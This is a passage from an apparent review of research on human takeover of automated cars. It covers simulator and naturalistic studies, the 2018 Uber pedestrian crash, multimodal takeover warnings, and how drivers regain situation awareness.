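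A Level 3 driver isn't allowed to sleep, because a sleeping person can't respond to a request. People break such rules, though. Tomzig and colleagues mention drivers who nap while using Tesla's Autopilot, which is only a Level 2 system. A car should therefore detect drowsiness early, while the driver can still recover quickly, and be able to stop without help if that fails.

### What the simulator leaves out

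Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang's team found that more realistic simulators didn't produce clearly different takeover times, which gives some support to the simulator results. But they grouped real cars with moving simulators, so the comparison can't show how people behave on a road. People in a simulator know that they can't get hurt and may feel less need to hurry. Which distractions delay people most is more likely to carry over to real roads than the exact delays in seconds, since there is no obvious reason why putting down a phone should be easier on a motorway than in a laboratory.

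Expectation is a more serious problem. People who volunteer for a takeover experiment know that something will happen, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions. Drivers were a second faster the second time, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Many of the averages therefore describe people with recent practice. On the road, a driver may get the first urgent request after months of uneventful trips, and could easily take a second longer to respond than the published mean.

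Recordings of ordinary driving pose a different problem because many takeovers have no request from which to time the driver's response. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. Excluding turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights left 6,206. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off. These drivers were supervising and had noticed something for themselves, as Level 2 requires.

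Even when drivers acted early, the danger continued for a moment. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, and in 78.5% of them the minimum time to collision was shorter in the next five seconds than in the five before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Some of this is inevitable, since a car that is gaining on another keeps gaining until the brakes take hold. But a reaction time measured to the first touch of the pedal ends before the riskiest moment.

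Wang and Zhou recorded the road and the controls but not the drivers' eyes, so their data can't show how distraction affects takeovers. They also looked only at takeovers that happened, so they may have missed crashes in which the driver never looked up.

### The operator who looked up too late

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's experimental system was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 44 mph. An employee sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road throughout and keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls.

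The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
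| 5.6 | Radar first detects the pedestrian |
| 1.2 | System recognises an imminent collision and holds back its response for one second |
| about 1 | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Operator starts to steer |

Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the system checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert her when the delay began. When an alert did sound, the car was about 3.6 metres from the pedestrian. The fastest average takeover time in Zhang's 520 conditions is 0.69 seconds, more than three times as long as the operator had after the alert.

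About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system warned the operator that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later, close to Zhang's average. She had no such warning before the crash, so avoiding it depended on her watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes.

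The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her at a lower speed. The distances support this. She was about 107 metres away, in plain view under the street lights, when the radar first detected her. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond would have covered 54 metres, and hard braking would then have stopped the car within another 22 metres. That leaves about 30 metres in which the driver could realise that a person at the edge of the road was going to keep walking.

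The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It also blamed Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. In the year before the crash, it had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy during occasional checks of cabin video. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video.

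Uber had also disabled the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with both features on, assuming perfect sensors. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, slightly less than the average takeover time, so it might well have come too late for a driver looking at a phone. The automatic brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path without any help from the driver.

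## Sound, light or vibration: experiments that compared takeover requests

An early takeover request doesn't help a driver who doesn't notice it, and a driver who is watching a film or talking on the phone may miss a light or a tone because their eyes or ears are occupied. Designers can also use a haptic warning, which the driver feels, such as a vibrating seat. *The effects of takeover request modalities on highly automated car control transitions* (Yoon, Kim and Ji, 2019) compared all seven ways of using light, sound and vibration, alone or together. Participants in a driving simulator responded to requests with no other task, during a phone conversation, while using a smartphone and while watching a video.

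*Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2021), a review of 25 simulator experiments, lists the times for Yoon's 20 drivers when they were watching video. With light alone, the drivers took an average of 2.42 seconds to press the button that gave them control. With light plus vibration, they took 1.88 seconds. The difference of 0.54 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 18 metres, is the largest between any two of the seven combinations. Only the differences from light alone were statistically reliable.

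Variation between drivers can easily mask a half-second difference in response time. Yoon and colleagues report large standard deviations, especially when people were talking on the phone or using a smartphone. In those two conditions, some participants who got only a light failed to take over at all. An average response time leaves those people out, so it can hide the light's main fault, which is that people miss it.

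### How a missed light distorts the average

Zhang and colleagues pooled comparisons and found that sound or vibration saved 1.41 seconds over light, but in Yoon's experiment sound alone saved 0.19 seconds and vibration alone 0.24. Two other experiments with the same seven combinations of sound, light and vibration help to explain why the results vary so much.

Huang and Pitts tested 24 students, each of whom took over 28 times at 60 mph when roadworks blocked the lane. Between requests, the students played a game of spotting the odd one out. Yun and Yang (2020), in *Multimodal warning design for take-over request in conditionally automated driving*, tested 41 people who typed on a phone, watched videos, read cartoons or played tablet games. At 100 km/h, they got a request six seconds before reaching a broken-down car. These are the average takeover times in seconds:

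| Request | Yoon and colleagues (video only) | Huang and Pitts | Yun and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.42 | 1.90 | 19.93 |
| Sound | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Vibration | 2.18 | 1.71 | 2.11 |
| Light and sound | 1.97 | 1.81 | 2.32 |
| Sound and vibration | 2.05 | 1.71 | 2.21 |
| Light and vibration | 1.88 | 1.63 | 1.73 |
| All three | 1.95 | 1.63 | 1.75 |

Yun and Yang's light was a red icon 19 millimetres across that flashed where a head-up display would project it on the windscreen, and most people looking down at a phone evidently didn't see it. An experimenter eventually told those who hadn't responded to take over, so the 19.93-second figure partly reflects how long the experimenter waited. On a real road, the average driver in that condition would have hit the broken-down car about 14 seconds before taking over.

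Huang and Pitts put their game in a corner of the screen that showed the road, and their light was a yellow circle on the same screen. Participants were already looking in roughly the right direction, and they responded slightly faster to light alone than to sound alone.

People who see a warning light respond almost as quickly as they would to a tone, but those who miss it respond very late or never, so designers can't allow for a light by adding a fixed delay to the time budget. Suppose four drivers in five notice the light and take over in 2.4 seconds, and the fifth notices it late and takes over after ten. The average is 3.9 seconds, which isn't close to any driver's time. Kim and colleagues list an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which people playing a tablet game took 6.91 seconds with light alone and 2.24 with sound alone. The pooled figure rests on only four or five studies,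 so one result like that could account for much of it.

In Yun and Yang's experiment, the averages for the six combinations other than light alone differ by at most 0.59 seconds. The standard deviations within each combination range from 0.44 to 0.77 seconds, so differences between drivers matter about as much as the choice among those six.

Light plus vibration was fastest or tied for fastest in all three experiments, and adding sound did not make drivers respond any faster. These results suggest that an extra channel doesn't always speed up the response. Kim and colleagues list an experiment by Razin and colleagues in which adding vibration to light and sound raised the average response time from 3.84 to 5.64 seconds. A second channel is still worth having, because a driver who misses the first may notice the second. The benefit of a third is much harder to find in the averages, although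 it might show up in rare failures that experiments with 20 or 40 people are too small to measure.

The advantage of vibration looks real, at least for these young volunteers. Huang and Pitts had each participant adjust the beep and the vibration until they seemed as strong as the light, so the advantage wasn't simply due to vibration being a stronger signal. Without such matching, an experiment compares one particular sound with one particular vibration, and a different loudspeaker could reverse the result.

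### A request without sound

Light plus vibration performed worst in a more recent experiment. In *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Cui, 2025), 30 people watched a television series on a phone while the simulated car drove through a city at 50 km/h. Seven seconds before a hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing or a crash ahead, they got one of four combinations of light, sound and vibration. The light was a red message on the instrument display, the sound was a recorded voice asking them to take over immediately, and the vibration came from a massage cushion.

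Drivers failed in 8 of 28 takeovers with light and vibration, compared with 5 of 86 with the three combinations that included the voice. Without the voice message, drivers took an average of 2.82 seconds to start responding and another 3.51 to grasp the wheel and brake, which used up 6.3 of their seven seconds. With the voice, the total was between 3.1 and 3.6 seconds.

The same combination was the fastest in three experiments and the worst in a fourth, most likely because people have to know what a vibration means. Huang and Pitts gave their participants ten minutes of practice with every signal, and Yun and Yang gave theirs three practice drives. Wang, Wang and Cui demonstrated one takeover, then presented each combination once without saying how the request would arrive. A buzzing massage cushion could easily feel like a comfort feature, whereas people can understand a spoken takeover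 request without training. Most people who buy or rent a car will be closer to the untrained group.

The conflict matters most for drivers who can't hear well. Even a request that uses all three channels leaves a deaf driver with light and vibration, the combination that worked well for practised people but badly for unpractised ones. Huang and Pitts accepted only volunteers with unimpaired hearing and touch, so their results don't show how well it would work for people who rely on it every day. A deaf driver might do better than a hearing driver who is waiting for a tone, particularly after getting used to vibrating alarms at home, but designers shouldn't assume so. The haptic signal that UN Regulation 157 requires is therefore more than a backup for these drivers, and it would be sensible to let the owner of a new car feel it and learn what it means before the first real request.

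Rough roads and the car's machinery also shake the seat, which a fixed simulator doesn't reproduce. A driver may miss a gentle vibration on broken tarmac even if it would be obvious in a laboratory, so it makes sense to test vibration alerts on the roughest road where the automation is allowed to operate.

### Do stronger requests make people brake harder?

A strong request could save a few tenths of a second but startle the driver into a violent manoeuvre. Wang, Wang and Cui report that drivers braked harder after sound plus vibration than after light plus sound, although they took over about as fast. They suggest that vibration creates a sense of urgency, but their statistics don't support the difference in braking. The paper gives an F statistic of 0.661 and a p-value of 0.011 for the effect of the request on braking. With groups of that size, that F statistic corresponds to a p-value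 of about 0.58, which means that differences at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time.

Hong and Yang (2022) provide better evidence in *Effect of multimodal takeover request issued through A-pillar LED light*. They tested eight combinations of lights, sounds and seat vibration on 36 people. The lights were on the pillars at either side of the windscreen, where a driver can notice them at the edge of vision. Both the lights and the vibration made people react faster but led to larger steering deviations. Vibration had a clearer effect than the lights on both reaction time and steering.

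A larger steering deviation may mean that a driver swerved clumsily or just turned the wheel more decisively. Measures like this can be badly misleading when the task is to change lanes. In Yun and Yang's experiment, drivers who got only a light had the steadiest lane position, deviating by 0.27 metres compared with 1.26 to 1.63 metres for the rest. This was because most of the light-only drivers had not moved out of the lane blocked by a broken-down car.

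Huang and Pitts found no sign that vibration makes driving harsher. Peak acceleration averaged 10.9 m/s² across the four requests that included vibration and 11.0 m/s² across the three that didn't. Drivers had to press the brake to switch off the automation, which may have hidden some of the difference. However, the same measure still showed the benefit of a longer warning.

Their participants also rated each request on scales from −2 to 2. They rated the combination of all three channels most useful (1.50) and light alone least useful (−0.15). On the scale from unpleasant to pleasant, light alone scored highest (0.54) and all three together scored exactly 0. People seem to find a strong request useful without enjoying it. The differences in overall satisfaction were small enough that they could be due to chance. Participants gave these ratings after a single session, though, and someone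 who gets a strong request on every commute may rate it lower.

A strong request therefore makes sense when the driver has only a few seconds, because vibration made people respond faster in several laboratories and the evidence that strong requests lead to harsher driving is mixed. When the car is approaching its exit and the driver has half a minute to take over, saving 0.2 seconds doesn't matter, and even a small risk of startling the driver is a reason to start with a gentle request.

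### Tones, speech and text

A tone can get attention in a fraction of a second, but a driver who has never heard it may not know what it means. A spoken sentence needs no explanation, but it takes a second or two to say. One solution is to play a tone and then speak. Forster and colleagues tried this with 17 people reading a magazine, according to Kim and colleagues. Adding speech to a beep didn't make the readers look up any sooner, but they got their hands on the wheel faster and were more satisfied with the request. Presumably the beep had already made them look up, and the words removed some doubt about what to do next.

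Speech doesn't perform best on every measure. In Hong and Yang's experiment, drivers had larger steering deviations after a spoken message than after an earcon, a short pattern of tones with an assigned meaning, but the result depended on the pillar lights. Steering was steadier with the earcon when the lights were on and with speech when they were off. Choosing a sound on that basis and adding lights later without testing the two together would be rash.

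Speeding up speech to save time seems to be a bad compromise. *Multimodal Displays for Take-over in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes an experiment in which people playing a game received a text message with added sounds. Earcons and ordinary speech gave the best performance and acceptance. Spearcons, phrases compressed until barely recognisable as speech, came last.

Designers can also make the wording more urgent. Politis and colleagues compared messages ranging from "Notice!" for a toll ahead to "Danger!" for an imminent collision. Varying the words and the vibration with urgency shortened takeover times, but Kim and colleagues note that drivers sometimes failed to take back control and strayed further in the lane afterwards. Roche and Brandenburg found that drivers responded faster to urgent requests when they had seven seconds but not when they had three, presumably because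 the view through the windscreen already showed them how urgent the situation was.

Adding text to a request is riskier than adding speech. Roche and colleagues found that people playing a tablet game took 3.24 seconds to respond to a spoken request and 4.61 seconds when the request also included text. They also steered less steadily with the text. Van den Beukel and colleagues added an icon of hands holding a steering wheel to a sound, and the average response time rose from 4.32 to 4.88 seconds. Drivers may have stopped to read or decipher something that the sound had already made clear. Van den Beukel's team found no measurable gain in situation awareness, so the extra time seems to have brought no benefit in either experiment.

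These results seem to conflict with the table above, where adding light to vibration helped. The difference may be that drivers don't have to read a flashing icon. A picture or a sentence on a screen takes time to look at, and in the first two seconds of a takeover the driver is usually better off looking at the road.

### Information before the request

The car can also give drivers information before a takeover request, while it is still driving. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, a display showed on a seven-level scale how well the automation was performing. Drivers who saw it took over faster and trusted the system less in snow and fog. The lower trust was probably an improvement, since the automation was near its limits.

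Köhn and colleagues interrupted a film every 30 seconds to show the road ahead. Drivers took over faster and knew more about the traffic, but it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the picture of the road and how much from breaking up the film. Few people would probably choose to watch films this way.

People quickly learn to ignore updates they can't use. Cohen-Lazry and colleagues sent messages to a gaming device and counted how often the players glanced at the road. Players looked up for about two in ten messages about what the car was doing, such as speeding up, and about eight in ten messages about nearby vehicles, such as one approaching from behind. Neither kind made takeovers faster. A driver who trusts the car has little reason to care that it is accelerating, so frequent messages of this kind mainly use up attention the driver will need for a later takeover request.

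### Signals that point the way

A vibration on one side of the seat could tell the driver to steer to that side, or warn of a hazard there. These meanings call for opposite actions, so a driver who guesses wrong could steer into the hazard. Huang and Pitts taught participants both systems and had them use each in turn. They took over in an average of 1.75 seconds when the signal came from the side to steer towards and 1.79 seconds when it came from the other side, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.087). The side of the signal also made no reliable difference to when they began changing lanes or to peak acceleration.

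Other experiments conflict on which side the signal should come from. Huang and Pitts cite one by Cohen-Lazry and colleagues in which drivers responded faster to vibrations on the side to steer towards, and one by Chen and colleagues in which they responded faster to sounds on the side to steer away from. Petermeijer and colleagues didn't tell their participants that the signals had a direction, and found no difference. Drivers' preferences were much clearer than the differences in performance, and 92% of Huang and Pitts's participants preferred a signal on the side they should steer towards. Because response speeds differ so little, that preference is a good enough reason to put the signal on that side, and it would help if every manufacturer did the same.

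A larger gain appears in Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Development of a Tactile Takeover Warning System*. They fitted a seat with ten motors. Three on the left meant steer left, three on the right meant steer right, and four in the backrest meant brake. Each pulse lasted 200 milliseconds, and the gap before the next one shrank as the hazard came closer:

Gap between pulses (milliseconds) = 38.07 × seconds to collision + 1.41

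The gap between the seat warning's pulses shrinks from about 306 milliseconds when a collision is eight seconds away to about 39 milliseconds when it is one second away, so the pulses almost merge. An experiment with 24 people playing Tetris compared this warning with an ordinary one of three identical pulses. When the hazard was four seconds away, the average takeover time was 2.05 seconds with the ordinary warning and 1.75 with the changing one. When it was eight seconds away, the averages were 3.12 and 2.04 seconds.

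The effect on slow drivers may be more valuable than the effect on the average. With eight seconds of warning, the standard deviation fell from 1.29 seconds to 0.66, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would have taken about 3.4 seconds instead of 5.7. But the new seat changed the direction, rhythm and number of pulses together, so a warning that simply kept buzzing after the third pulse might have achieved much of the improvement. The experiment also measured only how quickly drivers responded, not whether they moved smoothly in the direction the seat indicated or checked the mirror first.

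Directional instructions have another problem that simulator scores can't show. An automated system often requests a takeover because it can't interpret the scene, in which case it has little basis for recommending a lane. Directional signals make most sense for hazards the system has identified with confidence. When a sensor has failed, a request with no direction is safer.

### Putting the request on the windscreen

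A head-up display projects information onto the windscreen, so the driver can read it without looking down at the dashboard. This doesn't help someone who is looking at a phone, as Yun and Yang's ignored icon showed. Melcher and colleagues found only a small gain from putting the request on the phone as well, from 3.78 seconds to 3.44, which could have been chance. Their drivers also heard a sound, and the position of the visual request matters less once a sound has made people look up.

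An augmented-reality display on the windscreen can mark objects and lanes on the driver's view of the road, so it becomes more useful after the driver looks up. Kim and colleagues review four experiments with such displays. None found a reliable change in how soon drivers first braked or steered, but all four found that they drove better afterwards. Vibration produces faster first responses but doesn't consistently improve the driving that follows, which makes sense because a vibrating seat can't show drivers where the gap in the traffic is.

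Drivers can respond differently depending on what the display marks. Lorenz and colleagues showed some drivers the danger area in red and others a recommended path in green. A quarter of those who saw red braked to a stop without changing lanes, and none of those who saw green did. The drivers who saw green all followed similar tracks round the obstacle. That is reassuring if the recommended path is right, but drivers might also follow a wrong one. Less directive displays can also help. When White and colleagues displayed a reminder to check for hazards, drivers used their mirrors more and took over no later.

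Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, argue that the car should choose where to show a takeover request based on the road and the driver's gaze and mental workload. They ran two simulator experiments. In one, 37 people got requests 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the automation stopped. In the other, 29 people got a request 7 seconds before a hazard, either on the windscreen or on a tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the wheel. Based on the results, they propose a windscreen display and a longer warning for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and a lower display and a shorter warning for hazards in simple surroundings.

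The advice about hazards goes beyond the evidence. The experiment that varied the timing had no hazards, and the one with hazards always gave drivers seven seconds. "Complex" meant busy city streets in the timing experiment but fast rural roads in the display experiment. Giving drivers less time before a hazard conflicts with the results of both Gold's team and Huang and Pitts, so a manufacturer would need a direct test before trying it. Adapting the display is easier to defend, because a warning in the wrong place does little harm when a sound accompanies it.

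### Requests in stages, and a smell of peppermint

When a takeover is predictable, the car can inform the driver first and sound the alarm later. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which 32 people approached motorway exits. Some requests had a single stage, and others went from information to a warning to a command, using speech, moving graphics or both.

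With three stages, drivers looked at the road and took over faster, and they reported more trust and less mental workload. The benefit was greatest for women and for drivers who waited until the final command before responding. The second finding suggests that people who appeared to ignore the early stages were still getting ready. However, drivers may have benefited from hearing about the exit earlier, and one calm message at the same moment might have worked as well. The result applies only to planned takeovers.

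An early stage doesn't need to be urgent, so it could use a signal too slow for an alarm, such as a scent. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested peppermint in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*. Eighteen people watched a simulated car drive itself for at least 20 monotonous minutes before a beep signalled them to take over. An experimenter sprayed the scent at the moment of the beep in some trials and three seconds before it in others. People in a pilot test had taken about three seconds to notice the smell.

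Drivers took over after an average of 3.78 seconds with the beep alone and 2.12 seconds with the early scent. But only two of the eight drivers who got the early scent remembered smelling anything, so the peppermint is unlikely to explain most of that difference. Equipment faults also ruined 21 of the 54 planned trials, leaving six takeover times for the early scent, and each arrangement used a different version of the driving scenario. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether scent helps. Sixteen of the 33 remaining trials ended in a collision, including three of the eight with the early scent.

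Even with a faster sprayer, the scent would have to be cleared between requests. The team ventilated the room for at least five minutes after each scented trial. A car that reached a second set of roadworks sooner than that would release peppermint into a cabin that already smelled of it.

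## Drivers who watched the road and still crashed: a test-track experiment

At Level 2 the driver has to deal with hazards that the car misses and gives no warning of. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested on a Swedish test track whether drivers who are watching the road will respond to such hazards, as most research has assumed. Of 76 drivers whose car neither braked nor warned them, 21 hit an object in their lane, nearly all with their eyes on the road.

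### Half an hour behind another car

The drivers were Volvo employees who didn't work on automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h and kept its lane and distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds, or 60 metres, ahead. Drivers had already glimpsed the object on a curve before the car in front hid it again. Victor's team put that glimpse 14 seconds before the object. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back over the recordings for *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and put it at 11 seconds.

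The first group of 30 drivers got brief instructions to supervise and no reminders, and their car braked by itself. All of them looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight. In the longest glance, a driver looked at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the object appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the researchers added reminders and turned off the automatic braking. Looking away for 3.4 seconds triggered a message. Sixteen of these drivers read a two-page manual. The other 60 had half an hour of classroom training, which explained that the car doesn't detect objects on the road and that the driver must brake or steer round them. Half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. If they let go, they got a message after five seconds and a sound after ten.

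The reminders worked as intended. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the object, drivers who got them were looking at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first group. More than a quarter crashed all the same:

| Preparation | Reminders | Object | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
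| Classroom | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

Drivers with their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as the rest and didn't start steering any earlier. Groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the result may not apply when the car itself steers wrongly. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which the car drifted out of its lane and drivers intervened more successfully if the system made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to look up.

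An earlier failure didn't make drivers wary either. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane for each of the 16 drivers with the manual, and six of them let it drift. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

### Waiting for the car to act

After the drive, the drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. Those who crashed averaged 6.2 and those who didn't averaged 3.8. Pipkorn's team sorted them into 46 drivers with high trust, 26 with low trust and four in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

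The team also timed each driver's first visible sign of surprise, such as a change of expression or posture. It came about seven and a half seconds before the car reached the object, for drivers with high and low trust alike. The median driver with low trust then began steering 1.91 seconds before reaching the object, and the median driver with high trust 1.10 seconds before. At 70 km/h, those times equal distances of 37 and 21 metres, and swerving in the shorter time takes about three times as much sideways acceleration. Of the drivers who crashed, a third never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered and none braked.

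Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what the drivers expected. An obstacle looks bigger as the car approaches, and a driver who expects the car to brake will wait until the obstacle looks larger before reacting. They cite a simulator experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, in which adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for the car ahead, failed without warning. Its users braked later than people with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake for them.

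The drivers' own accounts fit this explanation. Of the 16 who crashed after classroom training, 11 told Victor and colleagues that they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop". Several trusted the car because it had made no mistakes during the half-hour drive, which seems to have influenced them more than the half-hour of training on its limits.

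Drivers rated their trust after they had hit or avoided the object, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings. Those who had just steered around it may have reported less trust in the car than they had felt beforehand. High trust also wasn't enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 drivers who reported it avoided the object. Those 25 tended to show surprise earlier than those who crashed, although the difference could be due to chance.

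Inattention probably played a part too. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. But among the 60 with classroom training, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Pipkorn's team also cite an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Drivers who have been looking around may need longer to make sense of the scene, even if they look back at the road in time.

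### Does a test track exaggerate the problem?

Fewer drivers would probably crash on a real road. The track had no other traffic, a test leader sat in the car, and some of the drivers who hit the bag said that this was a controlled test and that hitting it probably wasn't dangerous. Even on a real road, a driver might sensibly run over a rubbish bag rather than swerve.

The results with the inflatable car are harder to dismiss. Of the 30 drivers with classroom training who met it, 29 steered to avoid it and eight hit it, so at least seven of the eight who crashed had tried to steer clear. The car's strange appearance doesn't seem to be the cause either, because nobody crashed in the later balloon-car experiment by Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, where drivers got a takeover request.

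Drivers also respond late to ordinary hazards. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes a simulator experiment with hazards such as pedestrians stepping into the road. Automation had no consistent effect on when drivers first looked at the hazard, but with it on they braked or steered significantly later than when driving manually.

Evidence from real roads supports the same conclusion but is less precise. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a December 2022 crash in which a car with Level 2 assistance switched on hit a construction vehicle on a straight, well-lit expressway. Cones and signs marked the site, but the car gave no warning. The paper attributes the crash to over-reliance on the system, but a crash like this could equally happen to a driver who was looking elsewhere.

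However, Wang and Zhou's recordings of ordinary driving showed that supervising drivers often do step in. Those drivers probably knew their cars' weaknesses from experience, whereas most of the people on the track had seen half an hour of nearly perfect driving. The 28% crash rate is therefore a poor estimate for Level 2 cars in general, and is more relevant to a car that makes mistakes so rarely that its driver stops expecting them.

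### Which failures a warning can repair

A driver may hit an obstacle because they didn't see it, because they saw it but didn't realize it was in the way, or because they knew it was in the way but expected the car to avoid it. These failures look the same in crash statistics but need different remedies.

Warnings are best at getting drivers to look at the road. Even the simple reminders on the track were largely enough for this, and a sound or a vibration can get a driver who is reading to look up.

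A warning is less helpful to a driver who has looked at a hazard but not understood it. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed the object until the car in front swerved, although they had looked at it during the earlier glimpse. An alert at that moment might have made them search the scene again, but they would still have needed time to work out what was wrong and which way to go.

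A takeover request most directly corrects a driver's mistaken belief that the car will act, because it tells the driver that the car won't. Without a request, a driver can only wait to see whether the car responds. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) suggests that drivers may have been doing this when they spotted a hazard before the car had responded to it. The later balloon-car experiment fits this account, although its drivers also had far more than three seconds. With only three seconds, a driver who took Zhang's average time to respond would have had almost no time to spare.

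A car can't warn about a bag it hasn't detected. Warnings about other hazards may even make this problem worse, if drivers come to assume that no warning means no danger. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), which used videos of real driving, found that drivers judged the risk lower when a car struggled with a fork in the road but gave no reminder. Victor and colleagues concluded that a system should either cope without the driver or make it clear that the driver is in charge, for example by having the driver share the steering throughout.

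### How quickly the picture comes back

A driver who accepts the need to act still has to find out what is around the car. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how long this takes. Thirty-four people, most of them in their twenties, watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway, shown from the driver's seat of a car travelling at about 100 km/h. The clips lasted 1 to 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as faster than, slower than or the same speed as their own.

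| What participants had to reproduce | Viewing time beyond which they stopped clearly improving |
|---|---|
| Which lane the cars were in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
| Where the cars were | 12 s |
| Whether they were faster or slower | still improving at 20 s |

Drivers take longest to judge other cars' speeds because they have to find a car before they can watch it move. They need those speeds to predict whether a van will fill a gap. Gold's drivers who had seven seconds of warning acted after about three, when they would have known the lanes but probably not the speeds.

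However, people may not need the whole picture to make a good decision. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) repeated the test with 32 people and put a stationary car ahead in some of the clips. Participants first had to choose between going left, going right, only braking and doing nothing. After watching a hazard for three to nine seconds, they chose correctly 75–80% of the time, and longer clips helped little. The researchers think this is because the cars blocking the way round became obvious only at the end.

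When the left lane was blocked and participants correctly chose to go right, they left the blocking car off their plan in 31% of cases. They had already answered two other questions, so some may have seen the car and forgotten it. A test that relies on memory probably understates what drivers know when they turn the wheel.

The hazard also drew attention away from the traffic behind. At the end of the one-second clips, 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a stationary car ahead, compared with 48% when there wasn't. With longer clips, the hazard made no clear difference to how well participants rebuilt the scene.

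Tracking drivers' eyes avoids the problem of memory. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) asked drivers in a simulator to take control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a place where a hazard might be hidden. Drivers needed at least eight seconds to anticipate these hazards as well as people who had been driving all along. Those who had been driving all along detected nearly 40% more hazards than drivers who took control four seconds before. This is a harder test than avoiding a visible wreck, since nothing in the scene draws the eye to a pedestrian who hasn't appeared yet.

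### Awareness and spare capacity

Knowing where the other cars are doesn't guarantee a smooth lane change. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* compares situation awareness with spare capacity, the driver's capability minus the demands of the takeover. It uses 466 takeovers from a simulator experiment with the same design as Liang and colleagues' test of adaptive time budgets.

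The researchers measured both factors with questionnaires after each takeover and with eye tracking. They then trained a machine-learning model, which combined many small decision trees, to predict ten outcomes. It started with only the drivers' characteristics, such as age, experience, driving style and trust in automation. The table shows how much the typical prediction error fell when they added either factor:

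| Outcome | Adding situation awareness | Adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9% | no clear change |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | no clear change |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% |
| Feeling at risk | 13% | 26% |
| Satisfaction with the takeover | 16% | 37% |
| Sharpest steering | no clear change | 10% |
| Hardest acceleration | no clear change | 14% |
| Hardest braking | no clear change | 13% |
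| Minimum time to collision | no clear change | no clear change |
| Wanting more or less time | no clear change | no clear change |

Using both factors was never clearly better than using the more informative one alone. With both, the typical error in predicting takeover time fell only from 1.31 seconds to 1.12, which is still large for a time budget of seven seconds.

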